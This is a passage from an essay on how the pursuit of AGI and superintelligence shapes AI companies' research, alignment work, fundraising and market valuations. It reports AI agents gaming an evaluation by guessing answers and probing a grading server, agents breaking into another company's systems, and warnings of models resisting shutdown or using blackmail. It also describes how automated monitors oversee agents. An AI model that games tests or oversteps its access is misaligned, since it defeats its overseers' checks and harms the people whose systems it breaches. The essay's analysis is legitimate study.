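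The value judgements remain, though they are easier to see. One is the decision to give every area equal weight. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, a system that was perfect in nine areas but could store no new memories would score 90 per cent, yet it would be unable to learn a job. An employer would probably give memory more weight, though a mathematician might not. It is also unclear how well a theory of human abilities applies to machines, because skills that go together in people need not go together in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues do specify what they would test, whereas Morris and colleagues leave much of the generality debt unresolved because they do not fix the list of tasks on which a system has to reach a given percentile.

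A precise score may make benchmark-chasing worse, because it gives companies a number to advertise. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this problem, warning that developers can hide a missing ability behind a strong one. For instance, they can let a model reread a huge conversation record because it cannot form lasting memories. One could question Astra's 99.9 per cent on the same grounds, since compaction gives the model a summary of the game without changing the model itself. Precision does not address exclusion either. AI researchers chose the percentiles and the ten areas, with no formal role for the unions, nurses and teachers whose work the definitions are about.

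## How the aim of superintelligence shapes laboratories' programmes and alignment research

While researchers were trying to define AGI more precisely, executives at the companies that had popularised the term were starting to avoid it. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2025) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had dismissed AGI as a marketing term, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had expressed similar views. Meta now used the term "personal superintelligence", Microsoft "humanist superintelligence", Amazon "useful general intelligence" and Anthropic "powerful AI". In Exame's view, these terms meant much the same as AGI, and the companies wanted to escape the fear and confusion surrounding it.

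A new name affects research only if staffing, funding or the choice of problems changes along with it. Some of these companies did make such changes, though not always because of the name.

### New names and new programmes

Meta changed the most. On 30 June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the company's AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. "Developing superintelligence is coming into sight," he wrote in a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained. At first the change largely grouped existing teams under a new name. *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Shibu, 2025) lists the model, product and fundamental research teams among the organisation's parts.

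Meta's spending was new: it put $14.8 billion into Scale AI, which prepares training data, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. It also made Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, its first chief AI officer. Entrepreneur reports that Meta offered some recruits more than $200 million. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in the organisation, including some in fundamental research, but spared the new team that Wang had assembled to build its largest models. The cuts are better evidence of a change in research priorities than the memo, because they show which work Meta was willing to lose.

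It is less clear that the aim of superintelligence caused any of this. Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers that spring, and a company that wanted only to catch up with OpenAI and Google would also have paid heavily for good researchers. In a letter a month after the memo, Zuckerberg closely followed Good's sequence, writing that Meta's systems had slowly begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign that Meta might give away less of its work. Meta would have a commercial reason to do so as well as a safety reason, since a company that gives away a leading model also gives it to competitors.

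Microsoft's superintelligence programme followed a change in its contract with OpenAI, and the company would have had the same reasons to pursue the work under another name. Goldman and Kahn (2025) explain in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* that the earlier agreement had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and had capped the size of the models it could train. Once a new agreement lifted these limits, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, formed the MAI Superintelligence Team. Its chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, had joined Microsoft with him in March 2024, and other senior researchers shifted their focus from existing work, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). Microsoft also invested heavily in chips for the team. Goldman and Kahn thought the industry's talk of superintelligence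 was "better marketing than science" for now.

The research aim in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) is unusual, though. Suleyman favours systems for particular fields, with limits on their autonomy, because he expects people to find them easier to control. His main example is a diagnostic system that solved 85 per cent of a set of difficult published cases, against about 20 per cent for doctors (who, in Microsoft's test, had no books or colleagues to consult). A system that excels only at diagnosis is not superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. Microsoft was using the more ambitious term for something narrower than AGI. It is doubtful how much this narrower aim will restrict the company's research, because another of Suleyman's examples is a very general product, a companion that helps everyone with learning, work and daily life.

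Anthropic changed its vocabulary without any visible reorganisation. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei described "powerful AI" as a system that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. This is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. His co-founder Ben Mann prefers the term "transformative AI". Fletcher and Khan report that his test for it is whether employers who didn't know it was an AI would hire it for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

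### Automating AI research

OpenAI still uses the term AGI, so its change of aim is easier to see in its research plan. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the company knew how to build AGI and was beginning to look beyond it to superintelligence. If Good was right, the direct route from AGI to superintelligence is to automate AI research. That autumn OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI systems would do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) describes the project to automate research as the company's "North Star" for the next few years. The project combined work on reasoning, on agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

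This is an example of the promise-requirement cycle. Pachocki's public promise gave teams working on different problems a common deadline, and it obliged OpenAI to say later whether it had met it. On 6 September 2026, the company declared in *Research acceleration* that it had. OpenAI uses "automated research intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It published several measurements to support its claim, but published no threshold that a system must reach to count as an intern.

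Later that month Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its own work from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

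| Measure | Finding | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: running time of agents, compared with staff working time | 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August 2026 | Whether the agents' work was useful |
| OpenAI: successful tasks of four to eight hours in which a person had to step in | More than half, over six months | Tasks whose outcome was uncertain |
| Anthropic: share of AI research and development that Claude leads | 26 per cent in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February | How much faster the research went |

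OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks that take days, but its agents often needed help with tasks that take an afternoon, though human interns need help too. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a tiny part of what its agents produced, and people still decided what to study.

Neither company's figures show how much faster AI is improving. If a third of a researcher's time goes into choosing experiments and judging the results, and agents can't help with that third, she can work at most three times as fast, even if they do everything else instantly. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at Anthropic, where Claude produces code faster than people can review it. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa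 (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this implies a researcher's output at least doubled, but only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

Both companies were measuring themselves, and they had reasons both to exaggerate and to understate their results. Reporting rapid self-improvement can persuade investors and recruits that a company is ahead, but it also invites regulation. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, saying that a small staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. METR later reviewed a further risk report, from August, together with internal data, and concluded that the public version understated the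 acceleration.

The best outside evidence so far comes from that second review, which METR published in November 2026 after eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Relying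 on METR's judgement is better than relying on the company's, but readers still cannot check that evidence themselves.

Companies would probably have automated much of this work even without expecting superintelligence, because programming tools sell well and AI researchers are among the most expensive employees in the world. The expectation seems to have led them to choose research itself as the thing to automate, and to set dates for doing so. A company that expected only better programming tools would have little reason to tell the public every few months how close its products were to replacing its scientists.

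### Superalignment

Good's argument for building an ultraintelligent machine depended on the machine being docile enough to stay under control. Alignment researchers turned this condition into the technical problem of how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot check. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers. A rater can judge a recipe, but not a hundred thousand lines of code or a proof that few mathematicians could follow. Raters who reward whatever looks right to them train the system to produce work that looks right but may be wrong.

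OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to solve the problem of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, thought superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on a very large scale, and have it work out how to align its more capable successors. The safety programme thus relied on getting AI to do AI research, as did the programme to build superintelligence.

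The team's best-known experiment, from December 2023, used a small model in place of the human supervisor. Collin Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2, mistakes included, and measured how far GPT-4 rose above its teacher:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the weak teacher scores 60, the strong model taught by it scores 75, and the same model trained on correct answers scores 90, then the strong model has recovered half of the 30-point gap. On language tasks, with a modified training method, GPT-4 performed at about the level of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. It did not simply copy its teacher's errors, but it fell well short of what it could do. Burns and colleagues acknowledged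 that a superhuman model might imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is good evidence that an expectation can direct research, because in 2023 no customer needed a way to control superintelligence and no system had yet posed the problem in full. But the team lasted less than a year, and OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his group had struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, from people familiar with the team, that it never received the 20 per cent of compute it had been promised. The expectation of superintelligence led OpenAI to create the team and shaped its agenda, but apparently did not lead the company to put the team's need for compute ahead of the product teams'.

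Anthropic has since reported that in one week of July 2026, about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety. In the part of that research that AI carried out, the share was about 12 per cent. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, so the true share may be higher. These percentages can't fairly be compared with OpenAI's 20 per cent, which was a share of a stock of compute, promised over four years.

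### Who paid for alignment research

Philanthropists who took superintelligence seriously were funding alignment research well before companies spent heavily on it. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, gave about $7 million, mostly donated by Elon Musk, to 37 projects on making AI safe and beneficial. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which gives away much of the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, helped Stuart Russell found a research centre at Berkeley in 2016 with a grant of about $5.6 million. The next year it promised $30 million to OpenAI, then purely a non-profit, chiefly in the hope of influencing its approach to safety. In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, offered $10 million for outside research on aligning superhuman systems.

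Donors funded alignment research in 2015 because of what they thought AI would become. The rival explanations are weak, since nobody made money from alignment, governments did not compete over it, and the systems of the day could label photographs and play Atari games. A call for proposals can work like the chip industry's roadmap, because it lists the problems funders will pay for and gives academics a reason to describe their research in those terms. Some grant recipients would surely have studied similar questions anyway, under headings such as reliability, though nobody knows how many.

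### Preparation or distraction?

Supporters of this agenda can now point to existing problems. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, and they made more than a billion decisions that month, too many for staff to read. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or about 21,000 that month. A second system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. Researchers had foreseen that people would need AI's help to supervise AI, but they mostly imagined systems that were too clever to check, and much of the difficulty at Anthropic comes from the number of agents.

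Alignment research on future systems has also proved useful much sooner than researchers might have expected. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues, among them Leike, Legg and Amodei, showed that an AI could learn a task from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. They wanted a way to give advanced AI systems goals that are hard to write down. The technique later helped turn language models into chatbots that follow instructions, such as ChatGPT. That success also brought in the money and competition that many alignment researchers now worry about.

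Sceptics have a case too. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, nobody needed a theory of superintelligence to respond. OpenAI shut down the service on which it was training agents, restored it with tighter restrictions, and extended its monitoring. Most of that is ordinary computer security. A research community that had spent the previous decade on agents' access rights instead of on superhuman minds might have been better prepared. (Whether such work also draws attention from harms that AI already causes is a separate dispute.)

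The attempt to automate alignment research gives some support to both sides. In April 2026 Anthropic, which Leike joined after leaving OpenAI, reported an experiment similar to the Superalignment plan. Nine Claude agents looked for better ways for a strong model to learn from a weak one. They recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers. But according to *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, a summary of the study, the gains did not carry over to production models. Some agents also cheated. One guessed the most common answer to a maths problem, and another probed the evaluation server for the correct labels.

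In August, Anthropic reported a second experiment, in which Claude averaged 85 per cent on benchmarks of alignment failures, while the methods of six experienced safety researchers, working under the same rules, closed 20 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The company also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair alignment failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This was much closer to real use than the 2023 experiment, because the company meant to sell the model being repaired.

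AI agents evidently do well at alignment research when their results can be scored, but alignment is hard largely because nobody has a score that a capable system could not satisfy by cheating. The expectation of superintelligence seems to have prepared researchers for the supervision problem in general, but less for the form it first took. The important question now is whether automating research helps safety as much as capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track this, along with whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps up. It argues that benchmark scores, which make up most of the existing data, may not reveal either.

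### LeCun, Bengio and other aims

The best-known dissenter from Meta's new programme was Yann LeCun, who had founded the company's fundamental research laboratory in 2013 and shared the 2018 Turing Award. He holds that large language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because a machine does not learn how the physical world behaves by predicting text. He wants systems that learn "world models" from video and other sensory data, and that plan by predicting the consequences of their actions. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that would build such systems. He later told the Financial Times that the people Meta had hired for superintelligence were "completely LLM-pilled".

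That is one side's account of the split, but it fits with the job cuts in fundamental research. It suggests that Meta's pursuit of superintelligence narrowed the range of methods it would back. The goal does not require narrowing them. LeCun also hopes to build machines as capable as people, and objects to the term AGI mainly because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. Meta favoured language models because they had been improving fastest, and a company with no view on superintelligence might have made the same choice.

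Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, takes superintelligence as seriously as people at OpenAI do, but his research programme is nearly the opposite of theirs. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million from philanthropic donors. It aims to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely a claim is to be true and has no goals of its own. Bengio hopes that it will speed up science and that developers will use it to check what other companies' agents are about to do.

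## How the prospect of AGI and superintelligence raises money

Bengio relied on donors to start LawZero. Ilya Sutskever also wanted to make superintelligence safe, but he founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, which raised about $3 billion from investors in its first year. In April 2025 they valued it at $32 billion, though it had no product or revenue and Sutskever had said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. That valuation could make sense even to investors who thought the company was unlikely to build one.

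### A small chance of a very large payoff

Suppose an invented company will be worth $50 billion if it turns out to be an ordinary software business, and $10 trillion if it builds AGI before anyone else and keeps most of the profit. These numbers are purely illustrative, and both are in today's money. If p is the chance that it builds AGI first, an investor who cares only about the average outcome should value the company at

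value = (1 − p) × $50 billion + p × $10,000 billion

| Chance of building AGI first | Value of the company |
|---|---|
| 0 | $50 billion |
| 0.1 per cent | $60 billion |
| 1 per cent | $150 billion |
| 5 per cent | $548 billion |
| 10 per cent | $1,045 billion |

If p is 0.1 per cent, the company is worth roughly as much as its software business. If p is 5 per cent, the software business makes up less than a tenth of the value. A buyer who pays $300 billion has to believe that p is at least 2.5 per cent, but nobody can show whether the right figure is 0.5 per cent or 5 per cent, because no company has ever built AGI. Venture capitalists are used to long odds, but with ordinary start-ups they can look at thousands of past cases to see how often one returns a hundred times its cost.

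The $10 trillion is just as uncertain. Competitors might copy the technology, or a government might tax the profits or take over the company. Investors might also have little use for the money if AI made everything cheap, and no one could use it if AI killed everyone.

A private company also doesn't need to convince the average investor, because it needs only a handful of buyers and sells its shares to whoever will pay most. If estimates of p range from zero to 10 per cent, investors near the top of that range will set the price. A promise of AGI can therefore raise a lot of money even when most investors think it is nonsense.

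### What companies told investors

OpenAI built this logic into its legal structure. In March 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to OpenAI's non-profit parent. The cap matters only if returns might exceed a hundredfold. It also implies a minimum for p, since an investor who expected no return unless OpenAI built AGI would need at least a 1 per cent chance of the full payout to break even on average.

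OpenAI warned these investors that they could lose everything and advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. At a public event that year, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had no revenue and no idea how it would make any. OpenAI planned to build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system how to earn investors a return. He told the audience that they could laugh, but that he believed it. Commercial results therefore cannot explain the early investment, though Microsoft, the largest early investor, also gained a big customer for its cloud computers.

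OpenAI dropped the cap in 2025. Altman said it had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. In the example of the invented company, he was conceding that several firms will share the $10 trillion. He also had a more immediate reason to drop the cap, since SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, had made part of a $40 billion investment conditional on a restructuring.

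Anthropic used a version of Good's argument in 2023. According to a pitch deck that TechCrunch obtained, the company told investors that its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Investors who believed this had to invest early. So far the prediction of an unbeatable lead looks wrong, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept overtaking one another.

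Safe Superintelligence seems to be the clearest case of a valuation based on a promise. If its payoff were also $10 trillion, a valuation of $32 billion would require only about a 1 in 300 chance of success. But Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in early 2025, raised billions without making superintelligence its purpose. Murati promised AI that people could understand and adapt to their own needs. That July, investors put in $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, also before the company had a product. Investors were evidently willing to value famous researchers' companies in the billions whatever they promised, partly because a larger company might buy the whole team. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, and then hired its chief executive. The promise of superintelligence may account for some of the $20 billion difference between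 the two valuations, but the companies had different founders, so comparing them cannot show how much.

Belsunces Gonçalves adds that venture capitalists speculate ethically as well as financially. They can present an extreme risk as a duty by backing projects billed as protecting humanity. This description fits Safe Superintelligence well, though we can't tell whether the argument persuaded its investors without knowing what they said to each other.

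On 21 January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX launched Stargate at the White House, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. This was the largest sum announced alongside a promise of superintelligence, and about 135 times OpenAI's revenue in 2024. *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025) recounts that SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, told President Trump to expect AGI within his term. "AGI is coming very, very soon," Son said, and the next goal was artificial superintelligence, which he said would solve problems nobody had imagined solving.

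Son probably meant what he told the president, although people exaggerate on such occasions. Seven months earlier he had told SoftBank's shareholders that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence, and SoftBank later sold its shares in the chipmaker Nvidia to help pay for its stake in OpenAI. Some of the data centres would have been built without Son's beliefs, because OpenAI badly needed more computers to serve its existing customers. But OpenAI's revenue at the time does not explain the size of the plan.

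### Anthropic's prospectus

A prospectus is better evidence than a speech of what a company will stand behind, because American investors can sue over false statements in it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic has to balance this purpose against its stockholders' financial interests.

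In their letter in Anthropic's prospectus, the founders wrote, "To build AI is to harness cognition itself," according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They also told shareholders that by owning the stock they would be taking part in an effort to reach an age of wonders, according to a Polish report, Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*.

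Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in the filing by SpaceX, which listed its shares in June. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", about models that resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, and about recursive self-improvement, which could copy a hidden flaw from one model into the next. Companies have a legal reason to include such warnings in a prospectus, since they may be held liable for leaving out a risk. The filing is therefore weak evidence for the view, which critics sometimes express, that these warnings are a way to advertise how powerful the product is. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that he saw more than an ordinary technology risk, because Anthropic wants money to make AI more autonomous and concedes that its safety work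 may not keep up.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi thinks the company tried to sound as normal as it could and played down the danger. On his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If he is right, Anthropic is making a more sober version of the argument in the 2023 pitch deck, presenting the mechanism Good described as something any competitive AI company needs.

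### What revenue can explain

The journalist Brian Merchant took a sceptical view of AGI as a business story in *AI Generated Business*, a December 2024 study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power. He argued that the promise of AGI had brought OpenAI money and attention while it looked for a way to make a profit, and had helped it sell companies on automating work. It was reasonable at the time to doubt that the revenue would come, since OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of about $3.7 billion.

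The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the revenue has since come. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives Anthropic's results for the first nine months of 2026 from an amended filing, and Rzeczpospolita gives Anthropic's annual run rate, which is roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI is still private and publishes no accounts. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) repeats a figure that, according to an unnamed Reuters source, OpenAI gave investors. Tom's Hardware reported spending plans that the Financial Times had compiled for the four largest technology investors.

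| Company and measure | Amount | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | Full-year figure from the prospectus, where annual accounts must be audited |
| Anthropic, revenue from January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | From a securities filing, but interim figures are normally unaudited |
| Anthropic, run rate at the end of October 2026 | About $81 billion | The company's own adjusted measure, unaudited |
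| OpenAI, run rate in October 2026 | $50 billion | Unaudited and second-hand; OpenAI declined to comment |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, planned capital spending in 2026 | About $725 billion, up from $410 billion in 2025 | Companies' forecasts as of the spring, which cover more than AI |

The OpenAI figure is the least certain. Reuters' source said the company expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, while Axios had reported in late September that it was already close to that.

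Profit is less certain than revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion. Its net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and the value of what it owed noteholders increased when its valuation rose.

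The revenue growth needed to justify Anthropic's valuation helps show whether that valuation depends on a promise of superintelligence. After its first day of trading, on 19 November, the company was worth about $1.8 trillion, counting shares that it may still have to issue. If buyers want a return of 10 per cent a year and receive no dividends for ten years, it must be worth about $4.7 trillion in 2036. If investors then pay 25 times annual profit, and Anthropic keeps 30 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit, it will need revenue of about $620 billion a year. Reaching that from $81 billion would take growth of about 23 per cent a year.

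A business with $620 billion in annual revenue would be enormous, though Amazon's sales in 2025 were larger, and Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. An investor could therefore accept a $1.8 trillion valuation without giving any weight to superintelligence. The assumption about profit is more generous, because the company has just made an operating loss. The calculation also cannot separate revenue from expected capability, since customers will spend that much with Anthropic only if its models become much more useful than they are now. An investor who expects such an improvement may be expecting AGI, by a modest definition, without using the term.

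Investors' changing valuations of Anthropic before its listing also suggest that they were thinking about ordinary business. The Paypers reports that in early October prospective buyers thought the company might be worth as much as $2 trillion. They lowered this to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and discussed $1.2 to $1.3 trillion after a 6.4 per cent fall in the Nasdaq 100 on 5 November. If the price had rested mainly on a small chance of an almost unlimited payoff, one set of accounts should have made little difference, although weak results could also have made Anthropic look less likely to win the race. Analysts interviewed for WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) discussed the company's growth and the chance of an AI bubble.

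Anthropic plans to spend far more on computing power than its current revenue could cover. Reuters reported in September that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade. The amended filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, some of which run to 2045. Those commitments equal about eleven years of revenue at the October rate. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, which revenue from existing customers could cover if Anthropic had no other costs, but paying the later bills depends on growth.

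The large cloud companies have a simpler commercial case for building data centres. They rent computers to AI developers and other businesses, and can pay for much of the construction from existing profits. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2024 that the risk of investing too little was far greater than the risk of investing too much. People betting on AGI reason similarly, but his argument works for ordinary data centres, which Google could use for something else if demand for AI disappointed.

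Meta has no comparable cloud business, so its spending is harder to explain by current demand. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow to reach superintelligence was the greater risk. Better AI also helps Meta sell advertisements. That alone might have led it to spend heavily, but it probably doesn't explain Zuckerberg's willingness to risk misspending so much.

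### What interest rates suggest

Share prices cannot easily show whether investors expect AGI, because they also depend on which company wins and how much profit it keeps. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, look instead at real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect to be dead have little reason to save either. Both beliefs should push real rates up. A simple version of the relation is

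r = ρ + x + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer.

If ρ is 1 per cent and γ is 1, the real rate is 3 per cent with ordinary growth of 2 per cent and no risk of extinction. It rises to 11 per cent if people come to expect growth of 10 per cent, or if growth stays at 2 per cent and they see an 8 per cent chance of extinction each year. An observer therefore could not tell from a high rate alone whether people expected rapid growth or feared extinction. Long-term bond yields would reflect either belief even if the change were far off. If people expected growth to stay at 2 per cent for twenty years and then jump to 10 per cent, the average rate over thirty years would be nearly 6 per cent.

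When Chow and his co-authors first made the argument, in January 2023, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 1.5 per cent. They wrote that such low rates meant either that financial markets were right and transformative AI was unlikely within thirty to fifty years, or that markets were badly wrong about how soon it would come. They later compared countries and found that real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth, as the argument requires.

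One objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that the effect on rates depends on the kind of economic growth. The formula fits growth that gives people more of what they already have, since a tenth television is worth less than the first. But if AI produced a treatment for ageing, people might save heavily to afford it, and rates could fall. Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people who think AI may make them rich but may also take their jobs have a reason to save.

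Low interest rates are also consistent with a boom in AI companies. Bond yields reflect the beliefs of many savers, pension funds and central banks, while an AI company can raise billions from a few people with unusual beliefs. Those people could also bet against bonds, but the bet might take decades to pay off, and they could not collect if they were right about human extinction.

### Bond yields around model releases

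*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests whether bond prices move when investors learn something new about AI. The first version covered models released in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version uses 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model, and tracks US government bond yields for 30 trading days before and after each.

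Bond yields fell around the model releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. Some fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point, which is a large move for such a heavily traded market. The fall often began before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the model.

Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often a fall of this size would happen by chance. In one test, they replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times. In another, they kept the dates and shifted the whole record of yields backwards or forwards in time. They then corrected for having examined many bonds. Within 15 trading days of a release, the probability of so large a change by chance was 3.9 per cent on the first test and 8 per cent on the second. Within 30 days, it was about 13 and 15 per cent. Only the 3.9 per cent result is significant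 by the usual 5 per cent standard.

They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. They counted a release as good news about the pace of progress if the forecast date for general AI moved closer around that time (17 releases), and as bad news if the date moved further away (13 releases). Yields fell clearly only around the good news. This is the most persuasive part of the study because it links the bond market to what people learned about AI from a release, although it is puzzling that yields did not rise after bad news.

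Yields fell after the releases, although Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's account implies that good news about AI should raise them. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, an average release led investors either to expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or to see an extreme outcome (extinction, or a world with no scarcity) as about 0.1 percentage points a year less likely. Either response would be surprising after an impressive release.

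Other economists have proposed less strange explanations. AI may shift wealth to rich households, which save more of it and buy bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that good news about AI makes US government debt look safer, because a more productive economy would generate more tax revenue. Economists cannot tell from the data which explanation is right. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields fall when a company keeps its model to itself but rise when a developer publishes a model for anyone to run. Investors may therefore care about who will profit from AI as well as how capable it is.

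Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. They define "transformative" as having a large and lasting effect on living standards, a much weaker condition than superintelligence. Their test also covers releases of new models, not talk about AI. Measuring the effect of talk would require studying days when an executive made a prediction but released nothing, such as the day of the Stargate launch.

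### When a promise fails

In the early 1970s, British AI researchers depended heavily on the Science Research Council for funding. The council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluid dynamics, to assess the field, and published his report in 1973. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. They were raising the prospect of what were later called AGI and superintelligence.

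Lighthill judged that no part of the field had yet made the major impact its researchers had promised. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion." A program that considers ten options at each step has a thousand sequences to check after three steps and ten billion after ten, so a method that solves a toy problem can be useless on a real one. He had a higher opinion of work on industrial automation and computer models of the brain. He mainly criticized the research that was supposed to connect those two areas, especially work on general-purpose robots.

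The council cut its support, and AI research continued at only a few British universities. In the promise-requirement cycle, people usually respond to failure by revising a specification. In this case, the council stopped believing in the goal, and the researchers had no customers to replace the lost funding.

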